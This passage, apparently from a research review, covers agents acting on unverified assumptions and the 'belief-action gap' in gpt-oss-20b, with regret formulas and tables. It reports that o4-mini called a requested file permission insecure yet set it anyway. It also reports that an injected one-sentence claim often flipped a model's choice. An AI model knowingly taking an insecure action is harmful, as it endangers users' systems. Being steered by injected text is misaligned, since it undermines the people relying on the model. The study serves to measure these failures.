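These rates do not measure how often agents make bad assumptions in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably caused trouble. No user was available to answer questions, so an agent could avoid the mistake only by looking more closely or by stopping. The score also does not account for how likely or harmful a wrong assumption was, as the rule above would require.

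Telling the agent to pause and reflect before each step cut the overall failure rate across all 90 tasks from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1, so both models could evidently do better than they did by default. Reflecting was not always enough, however. In one task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that a requested file permission was insecure and named a safer one, but still set the insecure one.

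### Acting on what the model knows

An agent can have the right information and still not act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. It saw the whole grid, including the goal, at every step, so the experiment tests whether the model uses what it knows rather than how it deals with hidden goals.

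Let $v(s,a)$ be the value of the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, and let $b$ be the model's belief about the current state. The regret of an action then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_b\Big[\max_{a'}v(s,a')-v(s,a)\Big]=\Big(\max_{a'}\mathbb E_b[v(s,a')]-\mathbb E_b[v(s,a)]\Big)+\Big(\mathbb E_b\big[\max_{a'}v(s,a')\big]-\max_{a'}\mathbb E_b[v(s,a')]\Big)$$

The first part, the belief–action gap, is what the agent loses by not taking the best action under its own belief. The second is the value of knowing the state before choosing.

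The same split applies when the goal is hidden. Suppose the sign example had no sign, and an agent that gives A a probability of 0.6 sets out for B. It takes 8.8 steps on average. It would have averaged 7.2 if it had set out for A, and 4 if it had known the goal. Of its regret of 4.8 steps, 1.6 are the gap and 3.2 are the value of the missing information, which is the only part that probing can reduce.

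Okcu and colleagues estimated the belief from the model's internal activations and the values from its choices. They compared actions the model had to pick immediately with actions it chose after writing out its reasoning. The table gives the averages over 3,194 decisions.

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
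| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

They conclude that reasoning makes the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though the beliefs become less precise. The estimates are rough, however. On states not used to fit the estimator, its best guess of the model's location was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The grid shows the location, so the model may well have this information even when the estimator cannot find it in the activations.

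The values predicted 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the second set of values describes the model's choices better.

Other results do not rely on these estimates. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, each time making it choose an action and answer questions about its surroundings. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Of the 682 cases where the preferred action changed, only 14 also had at least one answer switch between right and wrong. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but walked into it.

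The written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a one-sentence claim that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7. It still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more.

The same method could show whether an agent with a hidden goal fails because it lacks information or because it does not use the information it has. Mastermind would suit this well because there are only 120 codes, so an experimenter can compute the correct belief after every answer without estimating it from activations. Optimal play also gives the value of each guess.
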